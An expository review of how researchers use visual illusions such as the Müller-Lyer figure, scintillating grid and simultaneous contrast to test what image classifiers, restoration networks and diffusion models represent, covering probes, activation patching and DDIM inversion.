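# Visual Illusions as Tests of What Image Models Represent

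## What is a visual illusion, and why show one to an image model?

A visual illusion is a picture or scene that people perceive as different from what is physically there. One of the oldest examples uses two small squares of exactly the same grey, one on a black ground and one on a white ground. Most people see the square on white as darker. If they cover both grounds with paper, the squares match, and when they remove the paper, the difference comes back. Psychologists call this effect simultaneous contrast. Poom (2019), in *Influences of orientation on the Ponzo, contrast, and Craik-O'Brien-Cornsweet illusions*, traces it to the scholar Alhazen, who lived around the year 1000. The chemist Michel Eugène Chevreul described it again in 1839, according to *Effect of stimulus width on simultaneous contrast*.

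Since the late 2010s, researchers have shown pictures like this to artificial neural networks, including programs that label photographs or generate pictures and chatbots that accept images. They want to find out what these networks compute internally and how closely this resembles human vision.

The two grey squares are the targets, the parts whose brightness people judge. The black and white grounds are the inducers, the surrounding parts that make the targets look different from what they are. A matched control is a picture as similar to the illusion as possible but without the inducer, or without the effect on people. Here it would be the same two squares in the same places on a single mid-grey ground. If a model still rates the right-hand square as darker, the white ground was not the reason.

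Good studies use more than one control. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, drew each of 25 illusions with the inducers present, reversed and removed. Reversing them (swapping the black and white grounds, in this case) should move the illusion to the other target, whereas a model that just prefers "left" or "top" would not change its answer. For 11 of the illusions, Watanabe also made the targets differ by 10% in some of the control pictures, to check that a model can detect a real difference in the property at all. Cheng, Horikawa and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing visual illusory experiences from human brain activity*, added a positive control, a picture in which the illusory line or colour really is there.

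Tests on image models draw on about half a dozen families of illusion. In brightness and colour contrast, the surroundings of a patch change how light it looks or what hue it seems to have. Size and line illusions distort length or size. A line with arrow tails at its ends looks longer than an equal line with arrowheads (Müller-Lyer), a disc among small discs looks larger than an equal disc among large ones (Ebbinghaus), and the upper of two equal bars between lines that converge upward looks longer (Ponzo). In illusory contours, people see edges that nobody drew, such as those of a bright triangle whose corners lie in the notches of three black discs (Kanizsa). Some still pictures seem to move, and the best known, Rotating Snakes, consists of rings of repeating light and dark steps that appear to turn. An ambiguous figure can be seen in two ways but not both at once, like the duck-rabbit,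 a drawing of a head whose long projections are either a bill or a pair of ears. The Thatcher illusion uses a portrait with the eyes and mouth turned upside down, which looks grotesque when upright but nearly normal when the whole portrait is inverted.

The terms "target" and "inducer" fit contrast and size illusions best. A duck-rabbit has no correct answer and so no error to measure, which is why Watanabe left out ambiguous figures and faces. Researchers can still test which reading of those figures dominates and what changes to the picture switch it.

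Some vision scientists object to the word "illusion" itself. Rogers (2022), in *When is an illusion not an illusion?*, argues that it has no coherent definition, because "what is there" can mean several things. One of his examples is the checker shadow, a picture of a chequerboard in which a light check in shadow sends the eye as much light as a dark check outside it. People see the shadowed check as lighter, which is wrong about the light reaching the eye but right about the paint on the board. The objection has little force when a network is shown the plain grey squares, because its input is an array of pixel values and the two squares have identical values. It matters more for pictures of scenes, because a network trained on photographs may well track surfaces, and an apparent error about pixels could then be a correct inference about paint.

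### How strong is an illusion?

Psychophysics, the measurement of what people perceive as an experimenter varies a stimulus in controlled steps, turns "looks darker" into a number. In the method of adjustment, a person changes one target until it looks equal to the other. That setting is the point of subjective equality. Its distance from true equality, as a share of the fixed target, gives the strength:

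strength = ± (fixed − adjusted) / fixed

The experimenter picks the sign so that a positive value means an illusion in the expected direction. Poom had 30 people do this with small discs on a ground that changed gradually from dark to light. The fixed disc had a luminance of 65 candelas per square metre (the unit for how much light a surface sends out). With the figure upright, the illusion measured 27%, so people's settings missed the true value by roughly 17 or 18 candelas per square metre. The Ponzo figure, with discs in place of bars, reached only 5.6%. Both are classic illusions, but one is about five times as strong as the other, so a report that a model "shows the illusion" leaves out how strong the effect is.

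People also differ in how strongly illusions affect them, and these differences vary from one illusion to another. In *Is there a neural common factor for visual illusions?*, Jastrzębowska, Ozkirli and colleagues (2026) had 30 volunteers adjust greys, lengths, sizes and angles in 13 illusions. Apart from close variants of the same figure, most illusion strengths correlated only weakly, so someone with a large Ebbinghaus effect need not have a large Müller-Lyer effect. Noise explains part of this, as repeated settings of the contrast figure, in particular, agreed poorly, but most correlations were well below what the reliability of the measurements would have allowed. There seems to be no general human susceptibility to illusions for a model to share, so models and people have to be compared figure by figure.

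The other common method is forced choice. The experimenter repeatedly shows two targets, varying the true difference between them, asks which is brighter, and looks for the difference at which the answers split evenly. This method is easier to use with models than adjustment is, because a classifier can't adjust a target itself. The experimenter can instead give it a hundred copies of a picture, with one target slightly lighter in each copy than in the last, and record where the output flips.

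### The networks

A neural network for images is a series of layers. Each layer takes numbers from the layer before it and combines them, using weights set during training, to produce new numbers. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. In many image networks they form a stack of maps, called channels, and each map has one value for every region of the picture. Researchers can therefore compare the activations over the left grey square with those over the right one.

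Discriminative models learn to name or sort images, while generative models learn to produce images like those in their training set. We might expect the two to treat a grey square differently. The right label for a photograph of a church hardly depends on the exact grey of one wall, so a network can label well without keeping that information, but a network that has to restore every pixel needs it. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (Ranka and Chopra, 2026) compares classifiers and a generator that all use self-attention, a mechanism that lets each patch of the picture draw on every other patch. Because the networks share this mechanism, a difference in how they respond to illusions suggests that the training task is the cause, but doesn't prove it, since they also differ in size and detail.

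A diffusion model is a generative model that learns to remove noise. During training, a program takes a clean image x_0 and mixes random noise into it:

x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · noise

The noise is a grid of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The subscript t is the timestep, or noise level, and a_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t rises. At a_t = 0.64, for example, the noisy image is 0.8 times the clean one plus 0.6 times the noise. The squares of the two weights always add to 1, which keeps the spread of the values about constant. At the highest timesteps, almost nothing of the image survives. Ranka and Chopra put the signal-to-noise ratio at roughly 0.001 at a timestep of about 980.

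The network receives x_t and t, and in the standard setup it predicts the noise. Training reduces the prediction loss, the average squared difference between the predicted noise and the noise that actually went in. Some models predict the clean image instead, but each prediction yields the other by rearranging the equation:

x_0 = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · noise) / √a_t

To make a new picture, a program called a sampler starts from pure noise, uses the network's prediction to remove some of it, and repeats this at lower and lower noise levels.

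In this task, a target's surroundings can influence the model's estimate of it. Once noise has covered a grey square, a single pixel carries little information about the original grey, so a good estimate has to pool neighbouring pixels and rely on regularities in the training photographs. Some researchers think these regularities are enough to shift the estimate in the same direction as human perception.

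### Why an error is more informative than a correct answer

A network that correctly outputs "equal" for the two squares may have compared their pixel values directly, may have computed the effect of each ground and then corrected for it, or may output "equal" for every pair of squares. The correct answer does little to show which. Accuracy in general has the same limitation. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* (Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues, 2021) points out that networks with close to human accuracy at recognising objects often fail on different images than people do, and that networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, rely on texture where people rely on shape.

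The direction of an error rules out more possible computations than the presence of an error alone. In the contrast figure that Jastrzębowska and colleagues used, the fixed grey square had a luminance of 38.58, the dark ground 17.46 and the light ground 75.06. A computation that uses only the squares gives the same result for two squares of 38.58. Subtracting the ground from the square gives about +21 on the dark ground and −36 on the light one, so the square on the light ground comes out darker, as it does for people. Averaging each square with its ground gives 28 and 57, so the square on the light ground comes out lighter. If the network's output matches the human direction, only subtraction among these three computations fits.

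Several accounts of human contrast predict the same direction of illusion, among them inhibition between neighbouring nerve cells, a rule that treats the brightest area as white and scales the rest to it, and a learned allowance for shadow. Poom tried to separate them by rotating the figure. The first two accounts, in their simple forms, predict that rotation changes nothing. If experience of a world lit from above plays a part, orientation should matter. The illusion's strength fell from 27% upright to 22% upside down, which suggests that experience plays some role. But Poom also cites demonstrations by the vision scientist Dejan Todorović of strong brightness illusions in figures that no shadow could explain, which count against a purely experience-based account. Even an experiment designed to separate these accounts left the question open for people, and finding that a network shares a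 single illusion is weaker evidence of how the network produces it.

### Biased output, biased activations and causal use

A claim that a model "has" an illusion can mean that its output is biased, that its activations carry the bias, or that its computation uses the bias. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

The output is biased if the label, words or generated pixels shift with the inducer but not in the matched control. This shift is the counterpart of a person's setting in an adjustment task, and its source remains open. In a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, the source need not be visual. Watanabe notes that such a model might give the illusory answer because it recognises the Müller-Lyer figure, whose explanation is in its training data.

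It is hard to establish whether the activations carry the bias. Most layers mix information from neighbouring pixels, so the activations over a square on black will differ from those over a square on white, whether or not anything in the network corresponds to "darker". To show the bias, the difference would have to be of the kind that a truly darker square produces. Cheng and colleagues applied this standard to people. They trained decoders on brain scans of seven volunteers looking at ordinary photographs, then scanned the same volunteers looking at gratings that induce an illusory line, and turned the decoded activity into images. Where the illusory line was at right angles to the real lines, the dominant orientation in the reconstructed image was closer to the illusory line in 61.1% of trials. The share was near zero when they replaced the brain data with features computed from the picture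 alone, so the procedure itself had not supplied the line.

The usual tool for networks is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from the activations. High accuracy shows that the property can be read out, but not that the network depends on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a layer can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) therefore recommends removing or changing the information and checking whether the later computation changes as expected.

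In ablation, the blunter method, researchers set chosen channels to zero and run the network again. Any damage might disturb a network, so they need to compare the result with the effect of switching off the same number of randomly chosen channels; Ranka and Chopra drew 500 random sets for this comparison. Activation patching is more selective. Researchers run the network on the illusion and store its activations, then run it on the matched control and replace one layer's activations with the stored ones. If the output moves towards the illusion, those activations are sufficient to produce the bias. The opposite substitution, from control into illusion, shows which activations are necessary for it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes the two directions as suited to different situations and calls them "denoising" and "noising", terms that have nothing to do with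 diffusion here. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that variations in the technique could lead to different conclusions about the same model.

Whether a probe can read information from a model's activations doesn't reliably show whether those activations affect its output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers, which process a picture as a set of patches, on an object-counting task. In the final layer, probes accurately recovered the count from the patches that showed objects, but activation patching there no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, activation patching flipped the prediction, although probes recovered little about the count.

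Patching experiments normally record only the change in the final output. Ranka and Chopra observe that, in an image generator, such experiments cannot detect a bias that influences later layers but fades before it reaches the picture. They therefore also measured the effect of ablation at a layer inside the network. A bias may have an effect there but none on the final picture, so researchers who claim that a model causally uses a bias need to say where they measured the effect.

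## Do networks trained to recognise objects respond to illusions as people do?

A network that labels photographs has no output for "this line looks longer", so researchers have mostly used two indirect methods to find out how it responds to an illusion.

In the probe method, researchers train a probe to judge which of two lines is longer, or whether a bar is level, using pictures that do not mislead people. They then test it on the illusion. The training pictures need to contain the same kinds of strokes and shapes as the illusion, because otherwise an error might only reflect unfamiliar input. In the similarity method, researchers run the network on the illusion and on comparison pictures, without further training, and measure how far apart the activations are. They count it as an illusion if a line with arrow tails gives activations closer to those of a longer plain line than to those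 of one of equal length.

A probe can make errors that are then attributed to the network. The similarity method needs no probe, but it usually compares whole pictures, so a difference may have nothing to do with the target. Researchers have also tested classifiers on illusory contours and, according to *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026), on the Thatcher illusion, but the most detailed work concerns length, brightness and tilt.

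### The Müller-Lyer figure

Zeman, Obst and colleagues (2013) used no photographs in *The Müller-Lyer Illusion in a Computational Model of Biological Object Recognition*. Their model, HMAX, imitates two kinds of cell in the visual cortex. Its "simple cell" layers compare small templates with every part of the picture. The templates are edges at twelve orientations in the first of these layers and patches sampled from the training pictures in the next. Its "complex cell" layers keep only the strongest response in each neighbourhood, so the exact position of a stroke matters less. A final classifier labels each picture "top line longer" or "top line shorter".

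The training set had 450 pictures of two horizontal lines, each with a cross at both ends. A cross contains the strokes of both an arrowhead and an arrow tail, and it doesn't change how long the line looks to people. The position of the lines and the length and angle of the fins (the short strokes at the ends) varied at random, so that the classifier could not rely on the outer edges of the figure. In the matched control pictures, the arrows on the top line pointed left and those on the bottom line pointed right, so each line had one head and one tail. The model classified 90.3% of these correctly.

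They then ran it on Müller-Lyer figures with tails on the top line and heads on the bottom one. When the top line was really the shorter one, accuracy fell significantly below the control level. When it was really longer, accuracy rose, though this rise fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067). By varying the difference in length, they found the point of subjective equality:

| Fin angle | How much shorter the top line had to be |
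|---|---|
| 20° | 41 pixels |
| 40° | 12.5 pixels |
| 60° | 0 pixels |

Human measurements imply a bias of about 47 pixels at 20° for lines of this length, so the model came close to people at that angle. As in people, its bias weakened as the fins opened, and it went in the same direction. But it disappeared at a smaller angle than in people, who still experience the illusion at angles up to 80°.

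In the control figures, the model's answers split evenly when the lines were equal, so a preference for the top line can't explain the bias. The psychologist Richard Gregory proposed a well-known explanation of the human illusion, in which people unconsciously take arrow tails for the far corner of a room and arrowheads for the near edge of a building, and scale the lengths to match. HMAX showed its bias after receiving only flat line drawings, so a bias like this can arise without any experience of rooms or buildings.

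Six years later, *Exploring Perceptual Illusions in Deep Neural Networks* (Ward, 2019) applied the similarity method to networks trained on ImageNet photographs, mainly VGG19, with VGG16 and InceptionV3 for comparison. Online volunteers looked at an illusion and chose which of two plain items matched it. One item was equal to the target, and the other was longer or shorter. Ward counted as a network's choice the item whose activations in the last layer before the labels were closer to those for the illusion.

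People matched the line with arrowheads to a plain line 16% shorter than its true length, and the line with tails to one 22% longer. For VGG19, both matches were too short, by 37% with arrowheads and 5% with tails. The gap between the two matches was 38 percentage points for people and 32 for VGG19, in the same direction. InceptionV3 did not differ significantly from people on this illusion.

The other figures worked less well. In the Ebbinghaus figure, people's matches for the central disc were 8% too small when it was surrounded by large discs and 9% too large when it was surrounded by small ones, while VGG19's were 49% and 59% too large. In the Ponzo figure, people matched the upper line to one 24% longer, but the network's choices were too irregular to estimate the strength of the illusion. In a fourth figure, a vertical line normally looks longer than an equal horizontal one, but the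 effect in people was only 1%, so we can conclude little from the network's failure on it.

Ward concluded that a Müller-Lyer illusion can emerge from learning to recognise objects, but there is a simpler possibility. Arrow tails extend beyond the ends of the line and arrowheads don't, so the figure with tails is wider. A comparison of whole pictures might match it to a longer plain line for that reason alone. Ward rejected the idea that the network was responding to the size of the whole display, because both Müller-Lyer figures were matched to lines that were too short. But that result concerns only the average match. The illusion is the difference between the two figures, which overall width could still produce. Ward did not include a control with neutral fins, which could have settled the matter.

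### Brightness and tilt

The scintillating grid has white discs where grey bars cross on a black background. As people move their eyes over it, black smudges seem to flicker inside the discs. In *ImageNet-trained deep neural networks exhibit illusion-like response to the Scintillating grid*, Sun and Dekel (2021) reasoned that a network with a similar illusion should treat white discs as more similar to black discs than to grey ones, even though white pixels differ more from black pixels than from grey ones.

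They darkened the discs from white to black in 20 equal steps. At each step they measured the distance between the network's activations and its activations for white discs. If the network only registered the change in pixels, this distance would keep growing. They measured any departure from steady growth as

deviation = largest distance at any lighter setting − distance at this setting

and counted negative values as zero. If the distance peaked at 1.3 for grey discs and was 1.1 for black ones, for example, the deviation for black discs would be 0.2.

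In VGG-19, the distance grew until the discs reached a luminance of 0.45 (0 is black and 1 is white) and then fell. ResNet-101, a deeper network, gave similar results. The drop was smaller when Sun and Dekel bent the bars into waves or doubled the size of the discs, and both changes also weaken the illusion for people. The drop was mostly absent when they moved the bars away from the discs, removed the bars, or darkened disc-shaped patches in ordinary photographs.

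The main worry about this result is that the distance could peak near a luminance of 0.5 simply because the bars had that luminance, so discs close to it almost blend into them and are hard to distinguish. To reduce this problem, Sun and Dekel drew a thin light rim around each disc, and they varied the rim and the background in further tests. They concluded that the illusion explained the results better than a loss of contrast or shape did. The results with wavy bars support this conclusion, because the drop is weaker there even though the discs still lie on grey bars.

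The deviation was close to zero in the early layers of both networks. In VGG-19 it appeared in the third of five blocks of layers and stopped growing in the fifth. The comparison with people is much weaker, because the only people who scored the illusion's strength were Sun and Dekel themselves. The effect reached half its maximum at a disc luminance of 0.45 for them, 0.3 for VGG-19 and 0.2 for ResNet-101. The human illusion also depends on eye movements, whereas these networks receive one still picture, so the causes can't be entirely the same.

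Zhang, Yoshida and Li (2024), in *Brain-like illusion produced by Skye's Oblique Grating in deep neural networks*, measured how strongly people see an illusion in which four level bars appear to tilt because of small black and white diamonds placed along them. Twenty-three volunteers turned plain bars until they matched the apparent tilt. The 144 versions of the figure varied in colour and in the size and arrangement of the diamonds. The average setting ranged from about 0 to 0.8 degrees. Zhang and colleagues labelled the 89 figures below 0.4 degrees "no illusion" and the other 55 "with illusion".

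They then used a version of the probe method that retrains the whole network. They trained eight ImageNet-trained networks further on 24,000 pictures of bars that really were tilted, teaching them to separate small tilts from large ones. All eight classified more than 90% of new pictures of this kind correctly. They then tested the networks on the 144 illusions, where every bar is level, and counted an answer as correct if it put the figure in the same group as people did. ResNet101 scored 90.28%, VGG19 scored 61.81%, and the others scored between 74% and 88%.

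A network not affected by the illusion would put all 144 figures in the small-tilt group, because the bars are level. It would be "correct" on 89 of them, or 61.8%, which is VGG19's score. The other seven networks scored higher, so they responded to at least some of the level bars as if they were tilted.

It is less clear that the networks' response increased with people's. Most of the networks were more accurate on figures of medium strength than on very weak or very strong ones. If the apparent tilt in the networks had increased with people's, most errors would have been near the 0.4-degree boundary, and the extreme figures would have been the easiest. Zhang and colleagues also did not test the direction of the tilt, because they discarded the difference between clockwise and anticlockwise before forming the groups.

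Zhang and colleagues also compared the activations for each illusion with those for a matching picture of bars that really were tilted. In ResNet101, the two were most similar in the early layers, and they took this as a sign that the illusion arises there. I think this is weak evidence, because activations in early layers closely reflect the pixel values, and a bar tilted by less than a degree covers nearly the same pixels as a level one.

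### Newer image encoders

The most extensive recent test comes from *MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2024), a toolbox of picture sets based on 30 findings from psychology. Its March 2026 version reports results for 15 networks, including vision transformers and modern convolutional networks, some of which were trained on captioned web pictures instead of ImageNet labels. For the size illusions, the researchers trained probes to estimate one property, such as the length of the central line, from scrambled figures, which contain the same parts as the illusion in an arrangement that doesn't produce it. They then ran the probes on the intact illusion.

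Most networks showed no Müller-Lyer illusion, and the results for the Ebbinghaus figure were mixed. Most did show the Jastrow illusion, in which the lower of two identical stacked arcs looks larger, but some of the estimates were about ten times the true size. Biscione and colleagues reported results from the layer with the largest difference between conditions, and warn that the pattern often varied from layer to layer. They collected no human data, so they could test the direction of an illusion but not whether its strength matches the human one.

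This result weakens the case for a general Müller-Lyer effect in object-recognition networks. The probes had to estimate the length of the line itself, whereas Ward compared whole pictures. Many of the networks also score highly on Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict brain recordings and behaviour, so a high rank evidently does not guarantee human-like illusions.

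In *Do deep neural networks perceive contextual visual illusions?*, Jang and Sinha (2025) report a more positive result for networks trained on ImageNet. They tested the Ebbinghaus, Ponzo, Müller-Lyer and Delboeuf figures. In the Delboeuf figure, a ring around a disc changes the disc's apparent size. Activations at the target's location varied with its physical size and not with its surroundings. But when Jang and Sinha decoded size from the whole pattern of activations, they found biases in the same direction as people's in the deeper layers. Their conference abstract describes these results as preliminary and gives no effect sizes.

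### Could simple filters produce the same errors?

Networks may respond to illusions as people do without anything like human perception. Each layer of a convolutional network applies small filters and often pools the results over neighbouring pixels, so strokes near the end of a line will affect any estimate of where the line ends.

Zeman, Obst and Brooks (2014), in *Complex cells decrease errors for the Müller-Lyer illusion*, tested where the bias arises in HMAX by attaching a classifier to each stage. The bias was present at every stage, and even when the classifier worked directly on the input picture, which means a simple classifier can produce the illusion without a network beneath it. In general, template matching increased the bias and pooling reduced it, so pooling isn't its source in this model.

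This might happen because a classifier that has learned to judge which line is longer will tend to treat dark pixels far out on the top line as evidence that the top line is longer. Arrow tails put dark pixels there. During training, every line end had a full cross, so the classifier never had to learn to discount outward strokes that appear without inward ones. Zeman, Obst and Brooks suspected that statistical regularities in their training pictures caused the bias, and they found that varying the positions of the figures more widely reduced it.

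The same problem could affect any study that uses probes, including Jang and Sinha's. One control would be to train the same probe on the raw pixels and check that it shows a smaller bias than the probe trained on the network's activations.

Even if filters cause the errors, the errors could still resemble human ones, because the human visual system also filters its input. Some psychologists explain the Müller-Lyer illusion this way, as the result of relying on coarse detail. A better test would use variants of the illusion that a particular filter account handles differently. People still experience the illusion when circles replace the fins or when the line between the fins is missing, but the HMAX experiments used only fins. The scintillating grid is harder to explain by simple local filtering, since the effect was nearly absent in the early layers and depended on whether the bars were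 straight.

Testing networks with random weights would help to separate the effect of architecture from that of training. Ward tested only networks already trained on ImageNet, as did Sun and Dekel. Zhang and colleagues call one ResNet101 untrained, but it too had been trained on ImageNet and lacked only the extra training on tilted bars. So these studies can't show that learning to recognise objects caused the illusions.

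### Where the results agree and conflict

The studies agree that some networks show some illusions in the same direction as people, and that changes that weaken an illusion for people, such as wider fin angles or wavy bars, can also weaken it in a network. They differ on which networks and figures this applies to. VGG19 responded as people do to the Müller-Lyer figure in Ward's test and to the scintillating grid in Sun and Dekel's, but Zhang and colleagues found no sign of the tilt illusion in it.

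Researchers also disagree about where the bias arises. Zhang and colleagues place it in the early layers, Sun and Dekel in the middle ones, and Jang and Sinha in the deeper ones, while in HMAX it was already present at the input. Some of these differences may be real, because the studies used different figures and the human illusions may not share a cause. But the researchers also used different measures. Apart from the two HMAX studies, the second of which replicated the first, no two of these experiments tested the same network on the same figure with the same method.

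## Do networks trained to remove noise shift brightness and colour as people do?

A network that restores damaged photographs is easier to test with an illusion than one that labels them, because its output is a picture. Researchers can give it two identical grey targets on different backgrounds and compare the grey values in the output, without a probe or a similarity measure. Diffusion models also learn by restoring pictures, but researchers first ran this test on much smaller networks.

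### Small restoration networks

In *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2018) trained networks with a single hidden layer of eight channels and filters 5 pixels wide. They trained one network to remove noise and another to remove blur, using 50,000 ImageNet photographs shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels. A third learned colour constancy, which here meant correcting a photograph for the colour of the light in the scene. Training reduced the average squared difference between the output and the undamaged photograph.

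They then ran the networks on five brightness figures. In White's illusion, identical grey blocks interrupt the bars of a black-and-white striped pattern. A block in a black bar looks lighter than one in a white bar, even when most of its border touches white. The targets in the Dungeon figure are large squares in a grid pattern, and those in the Hong-Shevell figure are the middle rings of two sets of rings. The luminance gradient figure has identical discs on a background that changes from dark to light, like the one in Poom's experiment. The Chevreul figure is a staircase of uniform grey bands, each of which seems to have a lighter and a darker edge.

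These figures produce two opposite effects in people. In contrast illusions, such as the luminance gradient, a target looks less like its surroundings than it is. In assimilation illusions, such as the Dungeon figure and White's illusion, it looks more like them. The greyscale results were mixed:

| Figure | Noise removal | Blur removal | Colour constancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dungeon | as in people | opposite | opposite |
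| Hong-Shevell | as in people | as in people | as in people |
| White | as in people, weak | as in people | as in people |
| Luminance gradient | as in people, weak | as in people | as in people |
| Chevreul | no match | as in people | no match |

The networks matched human perception in 11 of 15 cases, despite being far simpler than the human visual system. The matches depended on the size of the figure, however. The noise-removal network reproduced the greyscale Dungeon effect with the 4-pixel targets of the main test, but not with targets 8 pixels wide or more. Illusions of this kind also weaken for people as the pattern gets larger, but the network's result has a simpler explanation. Its two layers of 5-pixel filters let an output pixel depend on at most 9 by 9 input pixels, so the surround can barely influence the middle of a larger target. With filters 15 pixels wide, shrinking the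 targets from 4 to 3 pixels turned assimilation into contrast.

The follow-up paper *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues, 2019) trained networks with two or four hidden layers to remove noise, blur or both. These six networks shifted the targets in the same direction as people do in about 80% of cases. On the Dungeon figure, the earlier one-layer blur-removal network had shifted the targets the opposite way. The two-layer version matched people, but the four-layer version did not. If adding a layer or two can reverse the result, a match on one figure is weak evidence about the effect of the training task.

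They also tested DnCNN, a published 17-layer network for removing noise, which barely changed the figures. In the colour version of the Dungeon figure, both targets have a green value of 1. The two-layer noise-removal network returned 0.38 for the left target and 0.76 for the right, while DnCNN returned 0.98 for both. DnCNN also removed noise much more accurately, with an error of 2% against 10 or 11% for the small networks. The illusion figures contain no noise, so a good denoiser should change them very little.

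In this comparison, the network that did the task best had almost no illusions. This is a problem for one conclusion drawn from these studies, that illusions are a by-product of doing basic visual tasks well in natural surroundings. Gomez-Villa and colleagues reply that a 17-layer network is a poor model of early vision, which has few processing stages. They may be right, but then the illusions come from doing the task with limited means, not from the task alone.

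### Matching colours as people do in the laboratory

A network's output values are hard to compare with what people report, so the same study also simulated a colour-matching experiment that Ware and Cowan had run with human observers. A person sees a coloured patch on a coloured ground and picks the patch colour that looks the same on a neutral ground. For a network, a computer searches for the patch colour on the neutral ground that produces the same output at the patch's position as the original patch does on its coloured ground. The result is in the same units as a person's setting.

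The four-layer networks' colour matches shifted about as much as people's do, but towards the colour of the ground instead of away from it. The two-layer networks also showed this assimilation, but more weakly. DnCNN's shifts were tiny, and some were in the same direction as people's.

To find out why, Gomez-Villa and colleagues approximated each small network with a linear filter, which computes every output value as a fixed weighted sum of input values. This kind of approximation reproduced about 95% of the small networks' response, but only 40% of DnCNN's. For colour, the filter mostly blurred the image, so colour from the background spread into the patch.

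A blur of this kind is a sensible way to remove noise. Photographs vary mostly in coarse detail, while random noise is equally strong at every scale, so suppressing fine detail removes more noise than picture. Blurring also produces assimilation without anything resembling perception, so the matches on the Dungeon figure and White's illusion are weaker evidence of human-like perception than they seem. The networks trained to remove blur learned to strengthen fine detail, which tends to push a target away from its ground.

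### Fixed filters or learned statistics?

Before anyone tested networks, vision scientists had two kinds of explanation for these illusions. One needs no learning and is built from difference-of-Gaussians filters, which subtract a weighted average over a large area from a weighted average over a smaller one. For simultaneous contrast, this gives a shift in the same direction people see, as does subtracting the background from the square.

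Simply comparing a patch with its neighbours does not explain White's illusion. A grey block in a black bar has mostly white neighbours, so it should look darker, but people see it as lighter. ODOG (oriented difference of Gaussians) uses elongated filters at several orientations and sizes. A filter lying along the black bar compares the block with the black on either side of it, which makes the block lighter. The model then evens out the strength of the orientations so that the strong response to the stripes does not mask this comparison. FLODOG does this separately for each size of detail and within each neighbourhood of the picture. It has six orientations and five sizes, according to Ranka and Chopra, and it applies only to light and dark. CIWAM, the chromatic induction wavelet model, also splits a picture into detail of different sizes and orientations, and it covers colour.

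Filter models predict several illusions with few assumptions, but Roy, Roy and colleagues (2024) note in *BRI3L* that these models have trouble with more complex figures. Gomez-Villa and colleagues add that a model may predict an illusion correctly but fail after a small change to the figure, such as added noise.

The other explanation is based on what people and animals have seen in the past. The light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on both the paint and the illumination, and no calculation can separate the two with certainty. On this view, a grey looks light or dark depending on how it ranks among the greys that usually occur in similar surroundings. In 2007, Corney and Lotto trained a shallow network to estimate how much light surfaces reflect in synthetic scenes. *Color Visual Illusions* (Hirsch and Tal, 2020) reports that several lightness illusions shifted the network's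 estimates as they shift people's judgments.

Hirsch and Tal tested the idea on a much larger scale. They trained an invertible network, which can compute how probable an image is, on 16 by 16 pixel patches from a large set of scene photographs. For each illusion, they made 256 patches with the same surround, one for each target value from 0 to 255, and used the network to compute the likelihood of each patch. From these likelihoods they computed the target's percentile rank, the share of the total likelihood at or below its value.

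As an invented example, suppose a mid-grey target has a rank of 80 on a dark ground and 20 on a light one. It is lighter than most greys found on dark grounds and darker than most found on light grounds, so it should look lighter on the dark ground. The model predicted shifts in the same direction as people see for both simultaneous contrast and White's illusion, although the two figures seem to require opposite rules. For colour, the researchers did the same with hue and saturation.

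Hirsch and Tal's network does not test whether percentile rank predicts perceived brightness. They take that link from earlier experiments in which the two matched. This is the weak point, because the same statistics can predict the opposite illusion. In their simultaneous contrast test, the likelihood was highest when the target had the same value as its background. A denoiser trained on squared error outputs an average of the clean values that are plausible given the noisy picture. If the most plausible values are close to the background, it should pull a grey square on white towards white, which is assimilation. The small restoration networks showed assimilation with colour.

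So a network can learn the statistics of photographs and still err in a direction that people don't. The result also depends on whether someone measures the network's best estimate or the target's rank among the likely values.

The two explanations also overlap. A restoration network learns its weights from photographs, but after training they are fixed, like those of ODOG. In the small networks, the learned filter resembled both the statistics of photographs and the sensitivity of human vision to fine and coarse patterns. If those statistics shape the illusions, retraining the same network on pictures with unusual statistics, such as scenes in which small patches usually differ strongly from their surroundings, should change the illusions. Gomez-Villa and colleagues retrained a network on two calibrated photograph collections and found similar filters, but both collections showed ordinary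 scenes.

### Running a diffusion model backwards

Diffusion models allow a different measurement. DDIM is a sampler that uses no fresh random numbers when it removes noise, so its steps can be run in reverse. This is DDIM inversion. It takes a finished picture and moves it towards noise as follows:

1. The network receives the current picture and a noise level, and predicts the noise in the picture.
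2. The program subtracts the predicted noise to get an estimate of the clean picture, using the equation for x_0 given earlier.
3. It mixes this estimate with the same predicted noise in the proportions for the next, higher noise level.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches the chosen noise level.

The network starts with a clean picture but also receives a noise level, so it treats part of the picture as noise. Which part can depend on the surroundings.

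Gomez-Villa, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Art of Deception*, use the mixing equation from training, with the network's predicted noise in place of random noise:

z_t = √a_t · z_0 + √(1 − a_t) · predicted noise

where z_0 is the original. Take two identical targets with value 0, on a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, and a noise level with a_t = 0.9. The first term is 0 for both. If the network predicts noise of +0.1 for one target and −0.1 for the other, the second term gives 0.316 × 0.1 = +0.032 and −0.032. The targets are now 0.063 apart, about 3% of the range from black to white. If the prediction were +0.1 for both, both would become slightly lighter and remain equal. Nothing else in the equation differs between identical targets, so only the network's prediction can separate them.

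An inversion step moves a target away from the network's estimate of its clean value. Suppose the network receives the value 0 at a low noise level, with a_t = 0.99, and predicts noise of +0.1. Its estimate of the clean value is (0 − 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.995, or about −0.01. This is darker than the input, but the next inversion step makes the target lighter.

The same bias in a denoiser produces opposite illusions in restoration and inversion, at least for a single step from equal values. If a denoiser pulls a grey square on white towards white, its output shows assimilation. In inversion, the same pull makes the square darker, which is the contrast that people see. A network can therefore match human contrast in inversion while its restored pictures shift the other way. The bias may change over many steps, so a particular model may behave differently.

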